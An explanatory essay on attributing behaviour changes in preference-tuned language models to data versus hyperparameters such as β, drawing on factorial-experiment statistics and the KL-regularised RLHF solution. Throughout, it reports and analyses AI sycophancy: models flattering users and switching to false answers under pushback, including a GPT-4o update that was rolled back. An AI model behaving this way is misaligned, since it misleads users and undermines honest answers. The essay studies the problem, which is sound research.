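# Attributing behavioral change in preference-tuned models to data versus hyperparameters

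## What is preference tuning, and which choices go into a run?

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses, mark the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to give more responses like the better ones. This stage follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns from example conversations. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Much of a chatbot's manner comes from preference tuning, including its tone, the length of its answers, and whether it stands by a correct answer when a user objects.

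Suppose a team releases a new version of its assistant after replacing part of its preference dataset and halving β, the setting that controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. The new version agrees with users' mistakes more often. Comparing the old and new models cannot show which change was responsible, because the new model has both changes and the old model has neither. Statisticians call such changes confounded. The changes may also interact. For example, the new data might do harm only when β is low.

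In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI suspected that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It named a new signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor. This was an early assessment, and the post doesn't describe any run in which OpenAI removed one change and kept the rest.

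### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, if a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the chosen response corrects this to Canberra and the rejected one agrees with the user. The label is only relative. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both responses in a pair can be wrong, in which case the chosen one is just less bad.

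The Bradley–Terry model turns such labels into numbers. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that a judge's choice between two responses is a noisy reading of their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Given the prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ is the logistic function σ of the difference between their rewards. The logistic function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when $y_c$'s reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt.

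A reward model is a network that learns such scores from data. Developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that gives one number for each prompt and response. They then adjust the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the pairs. The reward model can then score responses that nobody labeled, but its scores only approximate what people want. If training pushes a language model too hard toward high scores, the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, a failure known as over-optimization.

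### The reference model and the two objectives

To limit over-optimization, developers keep the tuned model close to a reference model. This is a frozen copy of the model from which preference tuning starts, usually the SFT model. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

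Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the tuned model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. For each response drawn from the tuned model, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. The formula is the average of these logarithms.

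If a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time while the tuned model gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so the field's usual name, "KL distance", is slightly inaccurate, because a distance is the same in both directions. The version above grows large when the tuned model often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give.

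The standard RLHF objective combines the reward with this penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The objective is to find the model π that maximizes the expected reward of its own responses minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The team chooses β, the KL coefficient, before training, and a larger β pulls the model more strongly toward the reference model. The KL divergence itself is an outcome that the team can measure once training is under way. In RLHF proper, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) optimizes this objective in a loop in which the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the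 algorithm shifts the model toward the higher-scoring ones.

DPO, which dates from 2023, does without the separate reward model and the loop. The objective above has an exact solution (its derivation comes later), and rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β times the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the extra term and leaves the DPO loss:

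$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the logarithm just described, and θ stands for the weights that training adjusts. For each pair in the dataset, we calculate how much likelier the chosen response is under the model being trained than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale. We subtract the same quantity for the rejected response and multiply the difference by β. The logistic function converts the result into the model's implied probability that the chosen response is preferred. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, averaged over pairs.

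For the same pairs, halving β doubles the shift in log probabilities needed to reach a given implied probability. Before the first update, the tuned model equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied probability is 50% whatever β is. Raising it to 73% requires a difference of 1/β between the two logarithms, which is 10 when β is 0.1 and 20 when β is 0.05.

The loss depends only on the difference, so it can decrease without the chosen response becoming more likely. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the dataset.

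### Choices about the data

The preference dataset of OLMo 3, an open family of models, illustrates most of the choices a team makes about data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. In 125,000 pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the chosen responses and a very small model (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected ones. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The last 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

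The team had to decide on:

- the prompts, including their topics and whether they are single questions or whole conversations;
- the source of the responses, which can be the model in training (such data are "on-policy") or other models or people;
- the labelers, who may be human annotators or a judge model, though a simple rule can take their place;
- the mixture, meaning the share of each kind of pair;
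- the size of the whole.

A rule can label the pairs, as in the first part of the OLMo 3 data, where the larger model's response is always marked "chosen" and nobody compares the two texts. In mathematics, a rule can similarly mark a correct answer as "chosen" and an incorrect one as "rejected". When people or judge models label the pairs, they often grade on a scale of five or more points, and developers then reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected". This conversion also involves choices, such as which pairs to drop. For the runs in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026), removing ties and empty responses cut the training part of the HelpSteer3 dataset from 38,459 pairs to 36,264.

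### Choices about the hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are settings that a team fixes before training. Besides β, the main ones are the learning rate (the size of each step), its schedule (how the rate rises and falls over the run), the batch size (how many pairs go into one update) and the number of epochs (passes through the dataset). A configuration is one full set of these values. The number of updates equals the number of pairs times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size.

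The two lists are harder to separate than they look. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) always trained for one epoch with a batch size of 128. The OLMo 3 data, with 258,622 training pairs, gave roughly 2,000 updates. UltraFeedback, another public dataset, supplied 60,000 pairs and gave 469 updates. Swapping the dataset therefore removed about three quarters of the updates. The UltraFeedback runs also capped sequences at 2,048 tokens (word pieces), compared with 4,096 for the OLMo 3 runs. This cap is set like a training setting, but it also affects the data because it determines how much of a long response the model sees.

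DPO learning rates are typically between about $10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-6}$, and β is usually between about 0.01 and 0.3. Mahadik and colleagues tried learning rates from $8\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$ and β from 0.01 to 0.08. The values selected in the tuning runs of *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) were toward the upper end, with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a β of 0.2. The conventional default for β is 0.1, which *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) already described as the usual value. It also gave the highest accuracy on a legal test in a sweep in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), with 73.7% at β = 0.1, 72.9% at 0.2 and 70.1% at 0.01.

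Some runs fall well outside these ranges. The legal model did best at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, and the main runs in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* used β = 1. Blank and colleagues trained with β = 5. A value that large makes more sense in a variant of DPO that averages the log-probabilities over a response's tokens instead of summing them. Averaging makes the logarithms in the loss hundreds of times smaller for a long response, so values of β are comparable only between runs that use the same form of the loss.

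These settings matter a good deal. Mahadik and colleagues ran a grid of configurations on a 4-billion-parameter model, and the best and worst were about 295 points apart on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. With that gap, the better model's response would win about 84.5% of the time. The gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst configurations left the model rated lower than when it started. Each configuration was trained only once, though, so part of the spread may be chance.

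### Choices that are neither

Several decisions, including the choice of algorithm and reference model, belong on neither list. Switching from DPO to PPO, or to one of the many variants of DPO, changes the loss and sometimes the meaning of β. One variant, ORPO, has no reference model. In the usual setup, using a different SFT model as the reference changes both the starting point of training and the anchor for the KL penalty.

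A third choice is whether to use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This limits how the model can change and may call for a different learning rate. There is no simple conversion from the rate used in full fine-tuning, since the legal model and the β = 1 runs both used LoRA with learning rates that differed by a factor of twenty. Teams also choose the model size and the relative weights of several reward signals, and these reward weights were part of what changed in OpenAI's update. A study of data and hyperparameters has to hold each of these choices fixed or treat it as a separate factor.

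### Turning a behavior into a number

Here, a behavior is a tendency in a model's responses that can be expressed as a rate or an average over a fixed set of prompts. The most important ones are agreement with false claims, refusal, length, diversity and expressed values.

Blank and colleagues measured agreement with false claims in two turns. They first asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. They then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand for a correction, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The average over the 11 messages is the sycophantic agreement rate. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, it was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate depends heavily on the wording of the challenge. When the message named a particular wrong answer, every model switched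 more often, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

Refusal is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. Researchers measure it separately on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that sound harmful, because a team usually wants more refusals on the first set and fewer on the second. Length is the average number of tokens per response. It is the easiest of the five to measure but one of the easiest to overlook, because judges tend to favor longer answers and a rise in length can be mistaken for a rise in quality. To measure diversity, researchers sample many responses to the same prompt and calculate how much they differ in wording or meaning. The result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. To measure expressed values, researchers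 give the model survey questions or forced choices and record how often it takes each side, preferably varying the wording and the order of the options.

Many of these measures use a second language model as the judge, and judges can disagree. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models rank nine configurations by the quality of their chat responses. The rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for tuned models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but at −0.27 for those with 0.6 billion. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. At 4 billion parameters and β = 0.01, raising the learning rate from $4\times10^{-7}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$ made the model worse on chat benchmarks but better on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning.

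## What does it mean to say that the data, or a hyperparameter, caused a change?

A causal claim about a training run is a comparison with another run. "The new data made the model more sycophantic" means that the same training on the old data would have produced a less sycophantic model. Statisticians call such a comparison a contrast. The philosopher Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, writes the effect of a cause as a difference, which in slightly simplified form is:

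$$E(C \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W)$$

Here $E$ is the level of the outcome, $C$ is the cause, $C_0$ is its alternative, and $W$ is everything else that matters, which has to stay the same in both terms.

Causal claims about training often leave out $C_0$ and $W$. The alternative $C_0$ to a new dataset could be the old dataset or no preference tuning, and the two comparisons will usually give different effects. The background $W$ includes β, and the effect of the data may depend on β, much as a match lights only if there is enough oxygen (Northcott's example).

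Keeping $W$ fixed also requires decisions. A team that swaps in a smaller dataset can hold either the number of epochs or the number of updates fixed, but not both. The KL distance will probably also differ between the two runs. That difference is a consequence of the change, so forcing it to zero would remove part of the effect the team wants to measure.

### Four runs, two main effects and an interaction

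Suppose the team that replaced part of its preference data and halved β from 0.1 to 0.05 could train all four combinations of old or new data and old or new β, and measure how often each model agrees with false claims. The rates below are invented, but they follow a pattern that the mathematics of the KL penalty predicts. Each is an average over many seeds, so the differences between them aren't due to chance.

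| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | 40.5% | 64.9% |
| **New data** | 83.4% | 99.0% |

The rate rose by 58.5 points from the team's old model (top left) to its new one (bottom right). The new data raise the rate by 42.9 points when β is 0.1 and by 34.1 when it is 0.05. The main effect of the data is the average of these, 38.5 points. Halving β adds 24.4 points with the old data and 15.6 with the new, so the main effect of halving β is 20.0 points.

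Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, traces this definition to a 1935 book by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Here the interaction is 34.1 − 42.9, or −8.8 points. Starting from β, it is 15.6 − 24.4, which is also −8.8. Some statisticians halve this difference and would report −4.4, so readers may want to check which version a study uses.

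The halved version comes from *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935), which illustrates these terms with a trial on peas. Nitrogen fertilizer raised the total yield of six plots by 47.8 pounds without potash, but by only 19.6 pounds with it. Yates noted that the gap was small enough to be chance. But if the gap was real, a researcher who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have wrongly dismissed nitrogen as nearly useless.

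Yates also imagined two researchers who divide the work on a new crop. One tests fertilizers on a single variety, and the other tests varieties at a single level of fertilizer. Each can then object that the other's results may not hold under the conditions he himself recommends. Two colleagues are in much the same position if one compares datasets at the default β and the other tunes β on last year's data. Yates's remedy was the factorial experiment, which tests every combination. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, had already rejected the popular maxim that researchers should ask only one question at a time in a field trial.

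Bailey quotes the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who called testing main effects when there is an interaction, without additional input, "an exercise in fatuity". That seems too harsh for the table above, where the main effect of the data, 38.5 points, is within 4.4 points of its effect at either β. It would be fair if the new data raised the rate by 30 points at one β and lowered it by 30 at the other, because the main effect would then be zero even though the data had a large effect at both.

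### Confounding and aliasing

In practice, the team has probably trained only two of the four models, so it knows only the 40.5% and 99.0% results. The 58.5-point difference is the sum of the two main effects. Any split of that sum fits the two observations equally well, so data and β are confounded.

Training more copies of the same two models wouldn't separate the effect of the data from that of the hyperparameter. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a chemical process with four runs, two at 250 degrees with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200 degrees with 1.5%. The repeats make the estimate of the combined effect less noisy, but they can't show how much of it is due to temperature and how much to catalyst.

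A factor that nobody meant to vary can cause the same problem. In a barley experiment that began at Rothamsted in 1852, each form of nitrogen occupied its own strip of the field. All four plots with rape cake, a nitrogen-rich residue, did better than all four plots without nitrogen. Yates pointed out that the soil might have been more fertile at that end of the field. Similarly, when a new version of the training code is introduced along with a new dataset, either could have caused a change in the model's behavior.

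Aliasing is a related problem that concerns effects instead of factors. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) uses "aliases" for effects that a set of runs can estimate only as a sum. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* treats "confounding" and "aliasing" as synonyms, but the distinction is useful because effects can be aliased even when no two factors changed together throughout.

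For example, suppose the team also wants to test a higher learning rate, but can do only four runs instead of eight. It uses the higher rate for the old data with β at 0.1 and for the new data with β at 0.05, and the lower rate for the other two runs. Suppose also that the learning rate has no effect. The runs with the higher rate then average 69.75% and the others 74.15%, so raising the learning rate appears to reduce agreement by 4.4 points. This apparent effect is half of the interaction between data and β, which the design has aliased with the main effect of the learning rate. Researchers sometimes accept aliasing to save runs when they have reason to think the interaction is small.

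### Two orders, two accounts

Even with all four runs, the team can't say how many of the 58.5 points are due to the data. Suppose it starts from the old model and changes the data first. The rate rises from 40.5% to 83.4%, and halving β then raises it to 99.0%. Counted this way, the data contributed 42.9 points and β contributed 15.6.

Now suppose it halves β first. The rate rises to 64.9%, and the new data then raise it to 99.0%. In this order, β contributes 24.4 points and the data contribute 34.1.

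Both accounts are valid, because every step compares two runs that differ in one factor, and the steps in each account add up to 58.5 points. The team's history gives no reason to prefer one, because the team made both changes in the same training run. A team that trains only three of the four models gets one of these accounts and may not notice the other.

Crediting each change with what it does alone doesn't help, because the separate effects don't sum to the total rise. The new data alone add 42.9 points to the old model's rate and the lower β alone adds 24.4, for a total of 67.3 points, or 115% of the rise. An ablation study would start from the new model and undo one change at a time. Restoring the old data lowers the rate by 34.1 points and restoring the old β lowers it by 15.6, for a total of 49.7 points, or 85% of the rise.

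The effects overlap because a rate can't exceed 100%, so whichever change comes second can raise it less. Northcott discusses an extreme case of overlap, in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have done so if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with a world in which nobody fires, but none compared with a world in which Watson fires instead. Both claims can be true because they use different contrasts.

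One way to get a single pair of numbers is to average over the two orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a cooperating group's gains among its members. It attributes (42.9 + 34.1)/2, or about 38.5 points, to the data and (15.6 + 24.4)/2, or 20 points, to β.

With two factors, the Shapley values equal the main effects. With three, the main effects usually don't add up to the total change, because they leave out the three-way interaction (this follows from Yates's formulas). The Shapley value for each factor is its main effect plus a third of that interaction.

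The Shapley split treats the factors alike, and its shares always add up to the total change, but it is a convention. No two of the four models differ by 38.5 points, and a team that would never have halved β on the old data has little reason to give half the weight to the order in which β changes first. The split also depends on how the team lists its changes. If the team counts new prompts and new labels as two changes instead of one, β's share can change even though the models are the same.

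### The interaction depends on the scale

So far the interaction has been negative: the new data do less when β is low. On another scale it is positive. The log-odds of a rate $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$, the inverse of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. On this scale the four rates become:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| **New data** | 1.61 | 4.60 |

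In log-odds, the new data add about 2 when β is 0.1 and about 4 when it is 0.05, so the interaction is about +2. Equivalently, the new data multiply the odds of agreement by about 7 at the higher β and by about 54 at the lower one. These are the same models measured on a different scale. A move from 64.9% to 99.0% is fairly small in percentage points because the rate can't exceed 100%, but it is a very large change in the odds.

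The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentages are better for estimating how many users will get a false answer, while log-odds are more convenient for studying what training did to the model's probabilities. A weighted sum of the two scales could make the interaction exactly zero. Yates was clear that the rule that effects add comes from the statistician, not from the data.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the rates in the same order. In an example from Box (1989), *Do Interactions Matter?*, a hutch produces no rabbits when it is empty, holds only a doe, or holds only a buck, but produces eight when it holds both. Because three of the four outcomes are equal and the fourth differs, no rescaling can make the effects additive. Rescaling also can't remove the interaction if the new data raise agreement at one β and lower it at another. A report that data and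 β interact is therefore much more informative if it includes all four rates.

Box's more practical example was a factorial experiment at SKF, a ball bearing manufacturer. It showed that changing two features of a bearing together could make it last five times as long. Such bearings had been around for decades, and Box suspected that engineers had missed the improvement because they changed one factor at a time.

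### The debate over apportioning causes

Geneticists have long argued over the similar question of how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to the environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argues that this question has no answer for an individual when the causes interact. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

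Preference tuning looks more like the case of the mixer and the bricklayer. The data determine which responses training favors, and β controls how far the model moves toward them.

Researchers often try to avoid this problem by asking about variation instead. Analysis of variance takes a group of cases and divides their squared deviations from the overall average into a part for each factor and a part for the interaction. For the four rates in the example, in percentage points, it assigns 78% to data, 21% to β and 1% to their interaction. This adds one more answer to the question of what share is due to the data:

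| Method | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Change the data first | 73% | 40% |
| Change the data second | 58% | 80% |
| Average the two orders (Shapley) | 66% | 60% |
| Analysis of variance | 78% | 64% |

Lewontin's main objection was that analysis of variance is local, meaning that its results depend on which cases are in the group. Northcott illustrates this with invented heights for corn plants. Three fertilizers make a difference of 60 centimeters and three plant strains a difference of 10, so fertilizer accounts for nearly all the variation in the analysis. If the fertilizers were more similar and the strains more varied, the result could reverse.

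A study of preference tuning has the same weakness, because whether it finds that data or β matters more depends on how much it varies each one. A study that compares two very similar datasets over a hundredfold range of β will probably find that β matters most, but the result would probably be reversed if the datasets were very different and β barely varied.

Lewontin also warned that a small interaction term doesn't establish that effects add, since an analysis over a narrow range of conditions tends to understate the interaction. Even a small interaction can also affect attribution. In the example, it accounts for only 1% of the variance on the percentage-point scale, yet reversing the order of the changes moves 8.8 points of the attributed effect from one factor to the other.

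Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, agreed with several of Lewontin's observations and thought researchers still under-appreciated them. Northcott extended the critique in a later paper but didn't accept that questions about a single case are meaningless. Each cause has a definite effect once we name the alternative and hold the background fixed. If either the mixer or the bricklayer were absent, there would be no wall, so each man's effect, given the other's work, is the whole wall. These effects aren't shares, so they needn't add up to 100%.

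I think this is the right way to treat preference tuning, and it is easier to apply there than in human genetics. Instead of variance shares, Lewontin wanted the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. He thought such tables were impossible to obtain for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a range of environments. But a team with enough computing power can train the same reference model on every combination of data and hyperparameters it cares about, and the table of four rates is a small norm of reaction.

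Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objected separately that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors. That distinction matters here because "new data" covers a bundle of differences in prompts, responses and labels. Comparing runs on the old and new datasets measures the effect of swapping the whole bundle, and finding out which difference was responsible takes further runs.

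### Questions that have an answer

The share due to data has a unique value if the effects add up on the chosen scale, or if one of the factors has no effect at either level of the other. Otherwise it is better to ask what would have happened under a specific alternative:

- **What if we had kept the old data and still halved β?** The rate would have been 64.9%, which is 34.1 points lower than the new model's.
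- **What if we had kept β at 0.1 and still used the new data?** The rate would have been 83.4%, or 15.6 points lower.
- **Would either change alone have taken the rate above 90%?** No, it took both.

The team can also say which change mattered more, provided it compares making each change alone or undoing each change alone. The new data alone raise the rate to 83.4%, while the lower β alone raises it only to 64.9%. With both changes in place, restoring the old data lowers the rate to 64.9%, while restoring the old β lowers it only to 83.4%. Both comparisons use the same two models, which the team in the example never trained, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the rates can reverse the result.

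## Why does the effect of the data depend on the strength of the KL penalty?

In the four-run example, the new data raised the log-odds of agreeing with a false claim by about 2 when β was 0.1 and by about 4 when it was 0.05. The RLHF objective with a KL penalty has an exact solution in which every reward is divided by β. The rewards come from the data, so halving β doubles the data's effect on the log-odds.

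### The exact solution

Take a single prompt $x$ and suppose that training could give its possible responses any probabilities at all. The best choice under the RLHF objective is then:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

We multiply the reference model's probability for each response by a weight, $e^{r/\beta}$, that grows with the reward. Dividing by the average weight $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

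The proof is short. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective, for any candidate model π, leaves:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built the DPO loss on the same expression for the reward.

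The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory and to statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as evidence that updates it. When β is very large, the evidence has almost no effect and the reference model barely changes. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward.

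### From rewards to a change in behavior

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to calculate how much a behavior changes. Their β is the inverse of the usual one, so the formulas below have 1/β where theirs have β. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

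The left side is the change in the behavior's rate. The covariance on the right is the average of the product of $g$ and the weight, minus the product of their averages. It is positive if responses that show the behavior have larger weights on average than the others. Every quantity on the right comes from the reference model and the reward, so we can estimate the change without any training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does something similar, sampling 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model and reweighting them. The same samples can be used to predict the change for every β, but at a very low β a few samples carry almost all the weight, which makes the estimate unreliable.

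When β is large compared with the differences in reward, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the change is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)/\beta$, where $\mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$ is the covariance of the behavior with the reward itself. For a behavior with rate $p$ under the reference model, this equals $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the reward gap, which is the average reward of responses that show the behavior minus the average reward of those that don't. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the reference model almost never or almost always shows the behavior. Shapira and colleagues point out that training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident in its knowledge regardless of what the user thinks.

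### A constant extra reward

The result is simplest when all responses that show the behavior earn the same extra reward and the responses don't otherwise differ in reward. Their weights are then larger by a factor of $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, so the odds of the behavior rise by the same factor. In log-odds:

$$\text{shift in log-odds} = \frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}$$

The four rates in the example come from this formula. A base rate of 20% has log-odds of −1.39. If the old data produce a gap of 0.1 and the new data a gap of 0.3, the shifts at β = 0.1 are 1 and 3, which give rates of 40.5% and 83.4%. At β = 0.05, the shifts are 2 and 6, which give rates of 64.9% and 99.0%.

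The weak-push approximation does badly for the new data at β = 0.05, where it predicts a rise of 96 points from a base of 20%, giving an impossible rate of 116%. It works well for the old data at β = 1, where it predicts a rise of 1.6 points and the exact rise is 1.65.

The data determine the direction of the change, which β then scales. Suppose a third dataset had a gap of −0.1 because its labelers slightly preferred corrections. Agreement would fall from 20% to 8.4% at β = 0.1 and to 3.3% at β = 0.05. Halving β therefore makes the model more sycophantic with the first two datasets and less with the third, and has no effect if the gap is zero. The claim that a low β causes sycophancy is therefore incomplete without specifying which data the model was trained on.

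Raising β shrinks the shift toward agreeing with false claims but never quite removes it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing this agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. If agreeing responses earn a constant extra reward, the penalty equals that extra reward and works at every β. In general, though, the penalty depends on β, and they haven't yet tested the correction in training.

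### How labelers produce the gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap to the labels. The gap depends only on mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's false claim and the other corrects it. If data is unlimited and labelers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing response.

Small biases in labelers' choices can have a large effect on the model. If the odds are the same in every mixed pair, labelers choose the agreeing response 52.5% of the time with a gap of 0.1 and 57.4% of the time with a gap of 0.3. In the example, the second group of labelers would produce a model that agrees with 83.4% of false claims at β = 0.1.

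A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing responses beat corrections 70% of the time, but the other tenth win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds are −0.16. The equality can also fail if labelers' choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the labels favor agreement but the best-fitting rewards favor correction.

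They suggest two reasons why labelers might favor agreement. An agreeing response can feel more supportive, or the labeler may share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. They didn't test this conjecture.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in three human preference datasets with an automated grader. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the log-odds that the preferred response was the more agreeable one are about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.10, so the gaps in the example are realistic in size.

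These figures overstate the bias toward sycophancy, because the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, people chose the agreeable response more often than the alternative in Chatbot Arena (by 23.4 points) but less often in Community Alignment (by 2.3 points). If those preferences carried over to training, the two datasets would push the model in opposite directions on such claims, and a lower β would widen the difference.

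### How often the reward favors agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common positive gaps are in practice. They used factual questions, mostly from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and added pressure from the user, who either tentatively suggested an answer or doubted the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

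Agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked if the model was sure. Correction earned the higher reward on most prompts, so the overall change in sycophancy depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the labels. The two instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses, and the experiment didn't control for length or sentiment, so some of the measured gap could be a preference for an encouraging style.

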